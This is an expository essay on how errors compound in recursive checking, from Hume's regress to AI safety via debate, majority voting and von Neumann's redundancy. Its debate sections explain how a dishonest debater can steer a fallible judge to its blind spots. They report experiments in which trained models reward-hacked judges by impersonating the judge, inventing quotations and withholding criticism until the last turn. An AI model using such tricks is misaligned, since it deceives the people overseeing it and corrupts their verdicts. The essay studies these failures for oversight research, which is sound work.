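The argument has a poor reputation. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020) took the title of their paper, *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, from the philosopher David Stove's description of it, and they set out to find the exact mistake. They observe that Charles Sanders Peirce, Georg Henrik von Wright, Willard Van Orman Quine and Richard Popkin all took the argument to involve multiplying probabilities. On that reading, if each verdict in the series is 95% likely to be right when the one above it is right, confidence falls to 0.95²⁰, or 36%, after 20 reviews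 and to 0.6% after 100.

Quine objected that an infinite product of numbers below 1 need not be zero. For example, the product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, whose factors are 1 − 1/n² for n = 2, 3, 4, and so on, equals 1/2. He is right, but this requires each reviewer to be more reliable than the last and the later ones to be almost perfect. Peijnenburg and Atkinson consider the objection irrelevant because Hume was not writing about such unusual cases. They object instead that multiplication is the wrong operation.

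### A sum instead of a product

Suppose someone adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. They believe they are good at arithmetic, but even if they are wrong about that, the total could be right, because they may have been lucky or made two slips that cancelled out. Multiplying the probability that they are good at arithmetic by the probability that the total is right if they are leaves out this case. Its probability has to be added to the product to get the probability that the total is right.

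Let P(0) be the probability that the judge's verdict on a step is right, P(1) the probability that the auditor is right to call the judge reliable, P(2) the same for the auditor's auditor, and so on. Let α' be the probability that a verdict is right given that the verdict above it is right, and β' the probability that it is right given that the verdict above it is wrong. (These are not the judge's false-reject and false-accept rates.) Then

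P(k) = α'·P(k+1) + β'·(1 − P(k+1)) = β' + (α'−β')·P(k+1)

This is the rule of total probability. It holds whether or not the reviewers' errors are independent, as long as α' and β' are the true conditional probabilities. If these are the same at every level and the series settles at some value P, that value must satisfy P = β' + (α'−β')·P, which gives

P = β' / (1 − α' + β')

With α' = 0.95 and β' = 0.10, confidence settles at 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67. The table, which uses α' = 0.95 throughout, shows how P(0) approaches that value as the number of reviewers grows, and what happens when β' is zero.

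| | 1 reviewer | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | No end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β' = 0.10, top reviewer certainly right | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| β' = 0.10, top reviewer certainly wrong | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| β' = 0, top reviewer certainly right | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |

Hume's conclusion holds only in the bottom row. If α' is below 1 and the same at every level, confidence shrinks toward zero when β' is zero and otherwise settles at a positive value. For β' to be zero, a judge whom the auditor wrongly calls reliable would have to be wrong every time. With yes-or-no verdicts, that would be remarkable, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. With β' = 0.5 and α' still at 0.95, confidence settles at 0.91.

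Even a β' of 0.10 is low for a yes-or-no question, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. A judge who is right only one time in ten is making systematic errors that the auditor has failed to notice. The value at which confidence settles therefore depends on the kind of error the auditor misses. If the auditor fails to notice that a judge is guessing, the damage is modest, but if the auditor shares the judge's blind spots, it can be severe.

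Reviews can also raise confidence. In one of Peijnenburg and Atkinson's examples, the two conditional probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, and the person begins by giving each higher verdict an even chance of being right. As the series of reviews grows, confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The difference that one more review makes always shrinks. They conclude that the influence of remote reviewers goes to zero in Hume's regress, but the belief itself does not.

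The top two rows of the table show the same effect. Whether the top reviewer is right makes a difference of 85 percentage points when there is only one reviewer, but about 4 points when there are 20, because each level multiplies the top's influence by α'−β', here 0.85. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017), a book on endless chains of reasons, takes its title from this effect. The top's influence fades more slowly when each verdict depends more closely on the one above it. In the book's example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.04, the factor is 0.95, and with 25 intermediate links the two extreme assumptions about the top still give 0.85 and 0.59.

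Adding auditors of this kind only moves the estimate closer to the value that α' and β' imply. It doesn't make the judge better, because the auditors don't look at the step again or change the verdict. To make the verdict more reliable, somebody has to correct it or replace the judge.

### Objections and replies

The same dispute arose in the twentieth century without reference to Hume's text. The philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis claimed in 1929 that a probability must ultimately rest on something certain, because otherwise an endless series of factors below 1 would reduce it to zero. Bertrand Russell made a similar argument in 1948. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach wrote to Russell that he had left out the second term, and Russell admitted the mistake. Lewis did not concede, and replied in 1952 that he doubted anyone could show that such a series would settle at a value other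 than zero, even with the extra term. Reichenbach died the following year without answering. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give an example in which the conditional probabilities are 3/4 and 3/8 at every link and the series settles at 3/5.

Dennis Dieks has suggested a more charitable reading, in which Lewis meant only cases where the second term is negligible. Lewis's argument would then be valid, as in the bottom row of the table. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that Lewis had plenty of opportunities to state this restriction, and that it would leave his argument with few applications.

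Nicholas Rescher raised a different problem. If all anyone can say is that a claim has a probability of 0.9, that this statement has a probability of 0.9, and so on without end, he thinks they know effectively nothing about the claim. Atkinson and Peijnenburg point out that his description leaves out the probability that a statement is true when the one above it is false. When they set this to 0.3, the probability of the claim is 0.751 after ten rounds of revision and eventually settles at 0.75.

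This reply works only if somebody can supply the missing number, and a sceptic could doubt that number too. Atkinson and Peijnenburg allow for imprecise numbers. The final value rises with both conditional probabilities, so using their lowest and highest plausible values gives a range. If α' is between 0.93 and 0.97 and β' is between 0.05 and 0.15, confidence settles between 0.42 and 0.83. Confidence stays above zero, but an auditor who knew the rates only this precisely could not say whether the judge was right more than half the time.

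In one class of series, the top never stops mattering. This happens when α' approaches 1 and β' approaches 0 quickly enough at higher levels (faster than 1/n, where n is the level). In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, the probability at the top still has a weight of one half however long the series becomes. An organization would come close to this if its senior reviewers were almost always right or wrong together. Adding more of them would then give little protection against a mistake at the top.

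Other philosophers doubt that Hume's argument is about mathematical probabilities. According to Peijnenburg and Atkinson, David Owen objects that if the probability that the sum is 500,500 were zero, people would be certain that it is not. Hume, however, concluded that they would have no belief either way. Owen and Don Garrett therefore read him as describing how the force of a belief weakens. The recursion does not refute Hume on that reading, but it still shows how much to trust a verdict.

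In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican argues against an earlier step, Hume's claim that reason obliges people to review each judgment about their own reliability. He is more sympathetic to Hume's opening claim that even demonstrations are only probable for people who make mistakes. If Millican is right, an auditor can estimate the judge's error rate once, from experience, and stop there. The auditor also has a practical reason to stop after enough levels, because another review would hardly change the estimate.

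### Right answers from broken arguments

The formulas for chains and trees multiply probabilities, as Hume did. Whether that is a mistake depends on the question. A product correctly gives the probability that a claim and its support are both true. Atkinson and Peijnenburg mention that Mark Pastin read Lewis as asking for this probability, though they do not think it was the question at issue. The chain formula for a sound argument is also correctly a product, because the argument passes only if the judge gets every step right.

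For a tree, the formula r(d) = c·r(d−1)^b gives the probability that every node is right. This is also the probability that the final answer is right if a wrong sub-answer always makes the final answer wrong. A wrong sub-answer nearly always does so in a sum, because errors seldom cancel exactly, but a yes-or-no question can often still be answered correctly. For example, someone comparing two designs for a transit system may receive one wrong cost estimate and still choose the better design.

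Let g be the probability that a person who receives at least one wrong sub-answer still gives the right answer. Then the formula needs a second term, like the one missing from Hume's argument:

r(d) = c·r(d−1)^b + g·(1 − r(d−1)^b)

The first formula gave 30% for the tree with depth 4 and branching 3, where leaves and combinations are each right 99% of the time. If every question is yes-or-no and g = 0.5, the new formula gives 89%. All 121 nodes are right in only 30% of cases, but many of the errors don't affect the final answer.

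The improvement does not last as the tree gets deeper. The final answer is right 65% of the time at depth 10, and the figure settles near 61% at greater depths, not much better than a coin toss. Even perfect leaves would lead to the same 61% at those depths, because errors in combining answers outweigh the effect of the leaves' accuracy.

Counting on g is also unwise when somebody is trying to deceive the judge. Accidental errors may cancel or not matter, but a dishonest author can choose a false conclusion and a flaw on which it depends. If the judge passes the flawed step and makes no other mistake, the false conclusion stands.

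## How a debater can steer the ruling to a step the judge gets wrong

In a debate, the judge rules only on the step at the end of one path, so most of the errors that accumulate in a tree cannot occur. Suppose the judge gets any step wrong with probability e, regardless of which step it is or how the debaters reached it. If both debaters play perfectly, the outcome is wrong with probability e, however many steps the full argument has. For example, when every node is 99% reliable, a tree of 121 nodes is entirely right only 30% of the time, but a debate over the same tree ends in the right ruling 99% of the time.

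This assumes that the judge has nothing else to check. In the invoice dispute, the judge also confirms at each split that the two halves add up to the whole, so a debate over a million invoices involves 21 judgments. If the judge gets those checks wrong 1% of the time too, the chance of a wrong outcome is at most 21%, by the union bound. A full check would need about two million judgments.

### How noise affects the reward for honesty

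Training a debater to win makes it honest only if true claims win more often than false ones. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the judge errs on a step with probability e, and Bob finds the flaw whenever Alice's claim is false. If Alice argues for a true claim, she wins unless the judge errs, so her expected score is 1−e. If she argues for a false one, Bob leads the judge to the flawed step, and she wins only if the judge errs there, so her expected score is e. Her expected score is therefore (1−e) − e = 1−2e higher when she argues for a true claim.

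This gap is 0.98 when the judge errs 1% of the time, 0.6 at 20% and 0.2 at 40%. It disappears at 50%, when the judge's rulings are no better than chance. Uniform noise therefore weakens the reward for honesty but does not reverse it.

If the judge has a false-reject rate α and a false-accept rate β, a true claim wins with probability 1−α and a false one with probability β, a gap of 1−α−β. A judge can be heavily biased toward accepting or rejecting claims and still reward honesty if the gap is positive. The error rates from the 1983 syllogism experiments would leave a gap of 46 percentage points for inferences with unbelievable conclusions and 18 for those with believable ones.

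Both gaps are positive, so these judges do better than chance on both sorts of conclusion, but a debater may be able to choose which sort of step the judge sees. An honest argument that ends in a valid inference with an unbelievable conclusion would win 56% of the time, while a dishonest one that ends in an invalid inference with a believable conclusion would win 71%, so lying would win more often by 15 percentage points. The 1−2e result holds only if the error rate is the same for every step a debater could reach.

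*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* claims that random errors "should wash out over the course of training", which leaves only systematic errors to worry about. The sketch doesn't derive this, but the 1−2e gap supports it when the noise is uniform and there are enough debates. The number of debates needed to detect the gap from wins and losses is proportional to e(1−e)/(1−2e)², so a judge who errs 40% of the time needs about 43 times as many debates as one who errs 10% of the time.

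Random errors can still help a lying debater if some steps are noisier than others. If the judge errs 1% of the time on most steps but 30% of the time on a few, a liar gains by ending the debate on one of those few, and training will reinforce that habit. A true claim would still win at least 70% of the time and a false one at most 30%, so honesty would remain the better strategy. Even when random errors average out over training, they remain in each verdict, so anyone who relies on a single debate still faces the judge's full error rate.

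### When the judge always gets certain steps wrong

Suppose instead that the judge always gets the same 1% of steps wrong. A debater who can predict which steps these are can look for a path that ends at one of them.

Say Alice's claim is false and she can split it in m different ways, each of which puts the flaw in a different final step. She needs only one of those steps to be one that the judge wrongly accepts. If the errors fall on steps independently, the judge would catch the flaw in all m places with probability (1−e)^m, so Alice has a winning path with probability

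1 − (1−e)^m

| Ways to place the flaw (m) | Judge wrong on 1% of steps | Judge wrong on 0.1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

If Alice has two places to put the flaw at each split, she needs only nine splits to have 2⁹ = 512 possible endings. The depth of the debate made no difference when errors were random, but now each extra split doubles her options. Making the judge ten times as accurate offsets only three or four more splits.

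In the invoice dispute, Alice wins with her false total of 102 dollars if a smudge makes the judge read the eighth invoice as 16 instead of 6. Bob makes no mistake, but he points to the false number at each level, which leads the judge to the one invoice the judge misreads. Reading 6 as 16 supports a total of 102 but not one of 95, so e should count only errors that would help Alice's claim.

Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, also says in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots. A low average error rate does not rule this out. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers the assumption that a judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, but with that assumption alone we know little about how often the judge is wrong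 on the questions a debater would pick.

A dishonest challenger can do the same to a true claim. Suppose Alice presents a sound argument with n steps at its leaves, and Bob may challenge any one of them. If Bob can predict the judge's errors, he wins whenever the judge would wrongly reject at least one step, which has probability 1−(1−α)^n. With 100 steps and α = 1%, that is 63%, the same as the chance that a judge who checked all 100 steps would reject the argument. Having the judge check only one step doesn't lower this chance, because Bob picks a step the judge would get wrong.

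These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all 500 of Alice's options rely on the same misconception, they succeed or fail together, and her chance of winning is 1% instead of 99%. If they fall into 20 independent groups, each of which succeeds or fails together, it is 18%. If the judge's errors never coincide, so that at most one option works at a time, 100 options guarantee her a win. A judge's vulnerability to steering therefore depends on how its errors cluster and how well the debaters can predict them, as well as on its error rate.

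### What the honest debater can do in reply

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, the exchange ends when one debater resigns because it does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind. If the judge is about to accept a flawed step, Bob can try to expose the flaw another way. For example, if the judge thinks that a 10% rise and a 10% fall in price cancel out, Bob can point out that 10% of $100 is $10, which makes $110, and that 10% of $110 is $11, which leaves $99. The judge may get each of these smaller steps right while still holding the misconception.

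Suppose that wherever Alice puts the flaw, Bob has k ways to expose it, each ending in a different step. Alice then needs a place where the judge would get all k of them wrong. If errors are independent, any given place works with probability e^k, and she has at least one such place with probability

1 − (1−e^k)^m

With e = 1% and m = 500, her chance is 99% if Bob has one good reply, 5% if he has two, and 0.05% if he has three. A second good reply helps Bob as much as lowering the judge's error rate from 1% to 0.01%.

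Two replies may not be enough in a longer debate, however. If each reply opens a new dispute in which Alice again has 500 options and Bob has two replies, her chance of winning rises from 5% with one round to 70% with two and almost 100% with three. If Bob has three replies each time, her chance shrinks toward zero as rounds are added. A small difference in the number of good replies can therefore determine whether a longer debate helps or hurts the honest side.

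An honest Alice who faces a dishonest challenger can choose among different arguments for her claim. If she has ten sound arguments of 100 steps each, with no steps in common, there is a 99% chance that at least one contains no step the judge would wrongly reject. If each argument had 500 steps, she would need about 700 arguments for the same chance.

All of this assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge distrusts Bob, or holds a belief that affects every way of putting the point, extra replies do not help. A protocol's rules can also limit how freely a debater chooses the final step.

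### Game trees in which looking further ahead makes play worse

Computer scientists came across a similar problem in board games around 1980. In a procedure called minimax, a chess program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with a rough formula, and works backwards, assuming that each player picks their best move. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, showed that in an infinite class of game trees, looking further ahead makes the program's decisions "more and more random", although almost everyone had believed it would improve them. Nau later demonstrated this effect, known as game-tree pathology, in a playable game named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

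Minimax treats the rough formula's scores as exact, so it tends to pick positions that look good only because the formula is wrong about them. In a debate, the judge replaces the formula, and the steps that could reach the judge replace the positions. Debaters who can predict the judge choose their moves as minimax does, so they tend to steer towards steps that the judge would wrongly decide in their favour.

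When both of Alice's moves lose, the program has to score both resulting positions correctly to recognize that she is losing. If it errs on 1% of positions, it will wrongly score the position as a win for her about 2% of the time. If Bob always has exactly one winning reply, the error rate roughly doubles each time Alice moves, until it approaches 100%. After nine of her moves it is 99%, the same as for the liar with 512 possible endings.

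Yet chess programs play better when they look further ahead, so something about chess must prevent the pathology. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nau and colleagues reconciled the competing explanations in 2010. They found that the pathology was strongest in games with many possible moves per turn, little similarity in value between nearby positions, and a scoring formula with few distinct values. The pathology was not widespread in real games, though it could occur in parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a game played with seeds and pits.

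Nearby steps of an argument often resemble each other too, so a judge who is right about one may well be right about its neighbours. A liar with 500 options would then have far fewer independent chances to mislead the judge. But this similarity could leave an honest opponent with fewer independent replies. The number of distinct scores is less encouraging, since a yes-or-no ruling has only two.

*Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) offers another explanation. If each move changes the value of a position only a little, positions near the start are close to even, while those further down can be clearly won or lost. A formula is less likely to score a clearly lost position as won, so its errors become rarer with depth. In the paper's model, this drop in errors outweighs the way minimax amplifies them.

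Debate relies on a similar hope, that splitting a claim makes the pieces easier to judge. This protects against steering only if the judge's error rate falls faster than the number of places to hide a flaw rises. For example, if the judge is wrong about an undivided claim 10% of the time and each split doubles the number of places for the flaw, the error rate on each piece must fall below 5% after one split and below 2.5% after two.

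| Each split multiplies the judge's error rate by | Liar's chance of a winning path after nine splits |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 1.3% |

With a factor of 0.75, the debate becomes much less reliable even though the judge becomes 13 times as accurate. Ought's comparison of tree depths is too coarse to show which row applies to people.

Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a game-playing program with two scoring functions. The program showed the pathology, in which searching deeper leads to worse moves, when the function recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognized them at various levels. The counterpart in a debate would be a judge who can end the exchange as soon as one side is plainly wrong.

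Irving and colleagues deliberately do not let the judge end the debate as soon as the judge feels sure. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. The judge thinks Bali is obviously better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Stopping early would protect the judge from some steering, but it would also leave in place mistakes that the next reply would have corrected.

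Irving and colleagues also compare debate to Go, where even a novice can tell who won by counting the score at the end. That comparison leaves out the pathology, because Go's rules score the final position without error. Nobody has shown whether arguments put to a fallible judge behave more like chess or like Pearl's Game.

### Training debaters on a fallible judge's verdicts

A debater can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses without knowing them in advance. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make outputs that earned a high reward more common, so if a trick wins debates because of a systematic error by the judge, training will reinforce it. This problem is known as reward hacking.

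The experiments on this so far use a language model rather than a person as the judge, and they use tasks with checkable answers so that researchers can compare the verdicts with the truth. The judge reads a whole solution and any criticism of it, instead of ruling on one small step at the end of a path. The experiments therefore show whether debaters learn to exploit a judge, but they do not directly test whether a debater can steer the ruling by choosing how to split a claim.

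A 2023 attempt to train models to debate did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debaters argued over questions about a text with two possible answers, and each had to defend the answer it was assigned. In the 2026 experiments, one model writes its own solution and a critic may attack it, so any lie has to come from the debater instead of the experimenter.

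Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, used selection to imitate training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions, then simulated a debater who draws n of them and submits the one that a weaker judge model rates highest. This is close to the steering calculation, with n in place of m. On programming questions, raising n from 1 to 20 made the submitted solutions win more often but made them less likely to be correct. On visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so having more options does not always favour incorrect solutions.

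Adding a critic removed the harm on the programming questions. Selecting the most effective criticisms, instead of using what the critic first wrote, made no clear difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a debater using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts provide the reward. The debater was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The questions resembled those in a selective American high-school mathematics competition, and the judge solved about two thirds of them on its own.

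In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution, and her reward was the share of eight judge votes in her favor. Averaging the votes reduces random errors but not systematic ones. In the debate version, Bob wrote a short critique before the votes, and his reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run where Alice's reward depended on whether her answer was correct.

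Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of her solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also declared problems flawed and used an authoritative tone while skipping steps. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

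With the critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. These figures come from four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. In practice, nobody would have the correct answers needed to tell when to stop training.

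In the steering calculation, the debater searches each question for a step that the judge gets wrong. Impersonating the judge, however, works on many questions, so a debater who finds this trick once can keep using it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model judge's exploitable errors may vary less from question to question than the mathematics needed for the answers, which would make hacking easier to learn than mathematics.

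The critic also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every question, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players.

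They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and easily swayed the judge. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy close to what debate had achieved with the normal judge. This fits the calculation in which a second good reply makes steering much harder, though Alice's rebuttals also relied on capital letters and accusations.

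Training a critic to be persuasive when right proved hard. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking or defending Alice's solution. Bob improved only slowly, although another test showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is may still fail to convince the judge.

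The critic's exploitation of the judge was more obvious in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026). Wells, Velja and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to solve competition mathematics problems and criticize solutions, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. When each side had two turns, the critic learned to say first that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly when a copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge.

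The critic here acted as the dishonest challenger attacking a true claim, but it did not need to find a particular weak step. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word.

Even so, the proposer's solutions kept getting more accurate. This can happen when the gap 1−α−β is positive. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still win 20% of the time, compared with 5% for wrong ones, so the proposer gains by being right. A judge can therefore be useful for training even when its individual verdicts are poor. Wells and colleagues report only one random seed and spent more effort tuning the debate prompts than the baseline, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

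Kenton and colleagues found more evidence that telling the truth can still be the better strategy. They prompted Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a relatively mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a tendency acquired through training.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how well judges label solutions when nobody has trained the debaters against them. They tested five pairs of models on programming and visual logic problems, comparing debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends a solution and no critic replies. Debate improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. (The score, called macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well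 the judge labels right and wrong solutions.)

In the critic-judge pairs where debate helped, false accepts fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and false rejects hardly changed. The critics in those pairs were better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked what they said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a rewritten account, describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

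These error rates apply to arguments that models produce before they have learned which arguments win. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the judge based on Qwen3-30B classified solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, but the critic still learned to make it reject correct ones.

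## Repeating a judgment and pooling judges

If a judge's errors are random, asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer makes them rarer. The votes can come from one judge who answers repeatedly or from several judges who each answer once. Suppose each vote on a step is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. With an odd number n of votes, the majority is wrong if more than half of the votes are, which has probability

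Σ C(n,k)·e^k·(1−e)^(n−k), summed over all k > n/2

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k wrong votes out of n. With e = 10% and five votes, exactly three are wrong 0.81% of the time, four 0.045% and all five 0.001%, so the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 states the general result: if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a large enough jury is almost certain to be right.

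| Votes | Each vote wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 40% | Each wrong 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 35% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 32% | 68% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | almost 0 | 2% | 98% |

Majority voting raises the error rate on any step where individual votes are usually wrong. In the 1983 syllogism experiments, people accepted 71% of the invalid inferences with believable conclusions. If that rate held for every such inference, a panel of eleven would accept 93% of them by majority vote.

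For e below 50%, the Chernoff bound gives a simpler estimate. The majority is wrong with probability at most (2√(e(1−e)))^n. At e = 10% the quantity in brackets is 0.6, so each extra vote cuts the bound by 40%. At e = 40% it is 0.98, so each extra vote cuts the bound by only 2%. The bound overestimates the error (for eleven votes at e = 10% it gives 0.36%, about twelve times the true figure), but it shows that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of votes.

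Taking a majority vote on each step makes long arguments checkable. By the union bound, the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound 100-step argument stays below 5% if the error rate is below one in 2,000 steps. A judge who errs 10% of the time can meet this target with eleven votes per step. The majority then errs on about one step in 3,400, so the chance of error over 100 steps is at most 3%. With nine votes, the bound is 9%. Eleven votes per step require 1,100 judgments instead of 100, but the number of votes needed per step rises slowly with the argument's length. An argument of 1,000 steps needs 15 votes per step, and one of a million steps needs 29.

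The voting has to happen at each step. The same judge accepts a sound 100-step argument only about once in 38,000 attempts, so a majority vote on the whole argument would nearly always reject it.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step voting with language models on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes just over a million moves.

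Their system gave each move to a separate call of a model and kept asking until one answer led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

With p = 90% and a lead of four, the wrong answer wins 0.015% of the time, half as often as with eleven fixed votes. Reaching that lead takes about five votes on average. The system also discarded answers with warning signs such as faulty formatting, since a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models.

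Meyerson and colleagues state that this requires the right answer to be at least as likely as any wrong one at each step. They also took the division into steps as given, and every move had an exact answer that different calls could agree on, but few real arguments come already divided into steps with exact answers.

### How many extra questions noise requires

Giving every step the same number of votes is often wasteful. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) worked out how many questions various tasks need when each answer is right with some fixed probability above one half. The simple method repeats each question enough times that the majority answers are probably all correct, which multiplies the number of questions by a factor logarithmic in that number. They proved that only some tasks need this extra factor.

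The table shows how the number of questions grows with N when the acceptable chance of a wrong final answer is fixed. It leaves out constant factors.

| Task | Exact answers | Noisy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether all N statements hold | N | N |
| Find the largest of N items | N | N |
| Find an item's place in a sorted list of N | log N | log N |
| Sort N items | N log N | N log N |
| Decide whether at least half of N statements hold | N | N log N |
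| Decide whether an even number of N statements hold | N | N log N |
| Merge two sorted lists of N items | N | N log N |

Requiring every step to pass takes relatively few judgments, although errors did the most damage to long chains under this rule. It takes few because extra judgments go only to steps that look bad. Suppose a judge who errs 10% of the time checks a 100-step argument, voting on each step until passes lead by two, which clears the step, or fails lead by four, which rejects the argument. A sound step needs about 2.5 votes on average, so a sound argument needs about 250 judgments instead of 1,100. The judge rejects a sound argument at most 1.5% of the time, and a single flaw gets through 1.2% of the time.

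There is no such shortcut for deciding whether the number of true statements is even. Misjudging any one statement flips the answer, so each needs enough votes to make an error unlikely across all N. A rule that most statements must be true has the same problem when the number of true statements is close to half.

Feige and colleagues search a sorted list using a binary search that can backtrack. An ordinary binary search asks whether the item is in the upper or lower half, discards the other half and repeats, so it cannot recover from a wrong answer. Their version begins each step by checking that the item lies in the current range. A failed check suggests an earlier wrong turn, so the search returns to the previous, larger range. Each step goes in the right direction at least two thirds of the time (after a few repetitions, if necessary), so the search tends to move toward the item. It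 has to continue for a while after reaching a single position, so that it can still backtrack if that position is wrong.

These results require errors to be independent, even when the same question is repeated. Gu, Li and Xu (2025) describe this model in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, where each answer has an independent chance of being flipped. The model does not fit a judge who remembers their first verdict and repeats it, or one with a fixed misconception.

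### When combining the votes can also go wrong

So far, we have assumed that votes are counted without error. This is reasonable for yes-or-no verdicts, but in recursive checking a person may have to read three long answers and work out what most of them claim, and could misread them.

In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked whether a machine or a nervous system could compute reliably when every part sometimes fails. His basic part takes three yes-or-no signals and outputs the majority value, but with probability ε it outputs the opposite.

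Suppose the three signals should all be the same and each is wrong with probability η, independently. At least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is then wrong in two cases: the signals mislead a part that works, or the signals are right and the part fails. Adding the two probabilities gives the new error rate:

η' = ε + (1−2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Three copies of this arrangement can supply the signals for another vote, and so on. The table starts with signals that are wrong 30% of the time.

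| Rounds of voting | ε = 0 | ε = 8% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| 2 | 12% | 22% | 35% |
| 3 | 4% | 19% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 14% | 40% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 11% | 44% |
| No end | 0 | 11% | 50% |

Solving η' = η shows where the process settles. One solution is always 50%, at which the output is worthless. The other two are

η = ½ (1 ± √((1−6ε)/(1−2ε)))

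and they differ from 50% only if ε is below 1/6. Below that threshold, voting brings any starting error rate under 50% to the smaller solution, which is slightly more than ε. At or above it, each round adds more error than it removes, and further rounds of three-way voting lead to a coin toss however good the original signals were.

The threshold of 1/6 limits the error rate of whoever combines the votes. The voters' error rates only have to start below 50%. Even below the threshold, the result can't be more reliable than the last component, because nothing checks that component's output.

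A full computation is harder to protect because it also has to combine signals that are supposed to differ. Any one wrong signal may then spoil the output, so the error can reach ε + 3η. Von Neumann alternated such operations with three-way votes and found that his construction works only if ε is below 0.73%. Keeping the final error to 2% requires ε of about 0.41%. Each extra layer also roughly triples the number of parts, to about 3.5 billion for 20 layers. He called the procedure impractical, though he thought more voting between operations could raise the 0.73% limit.

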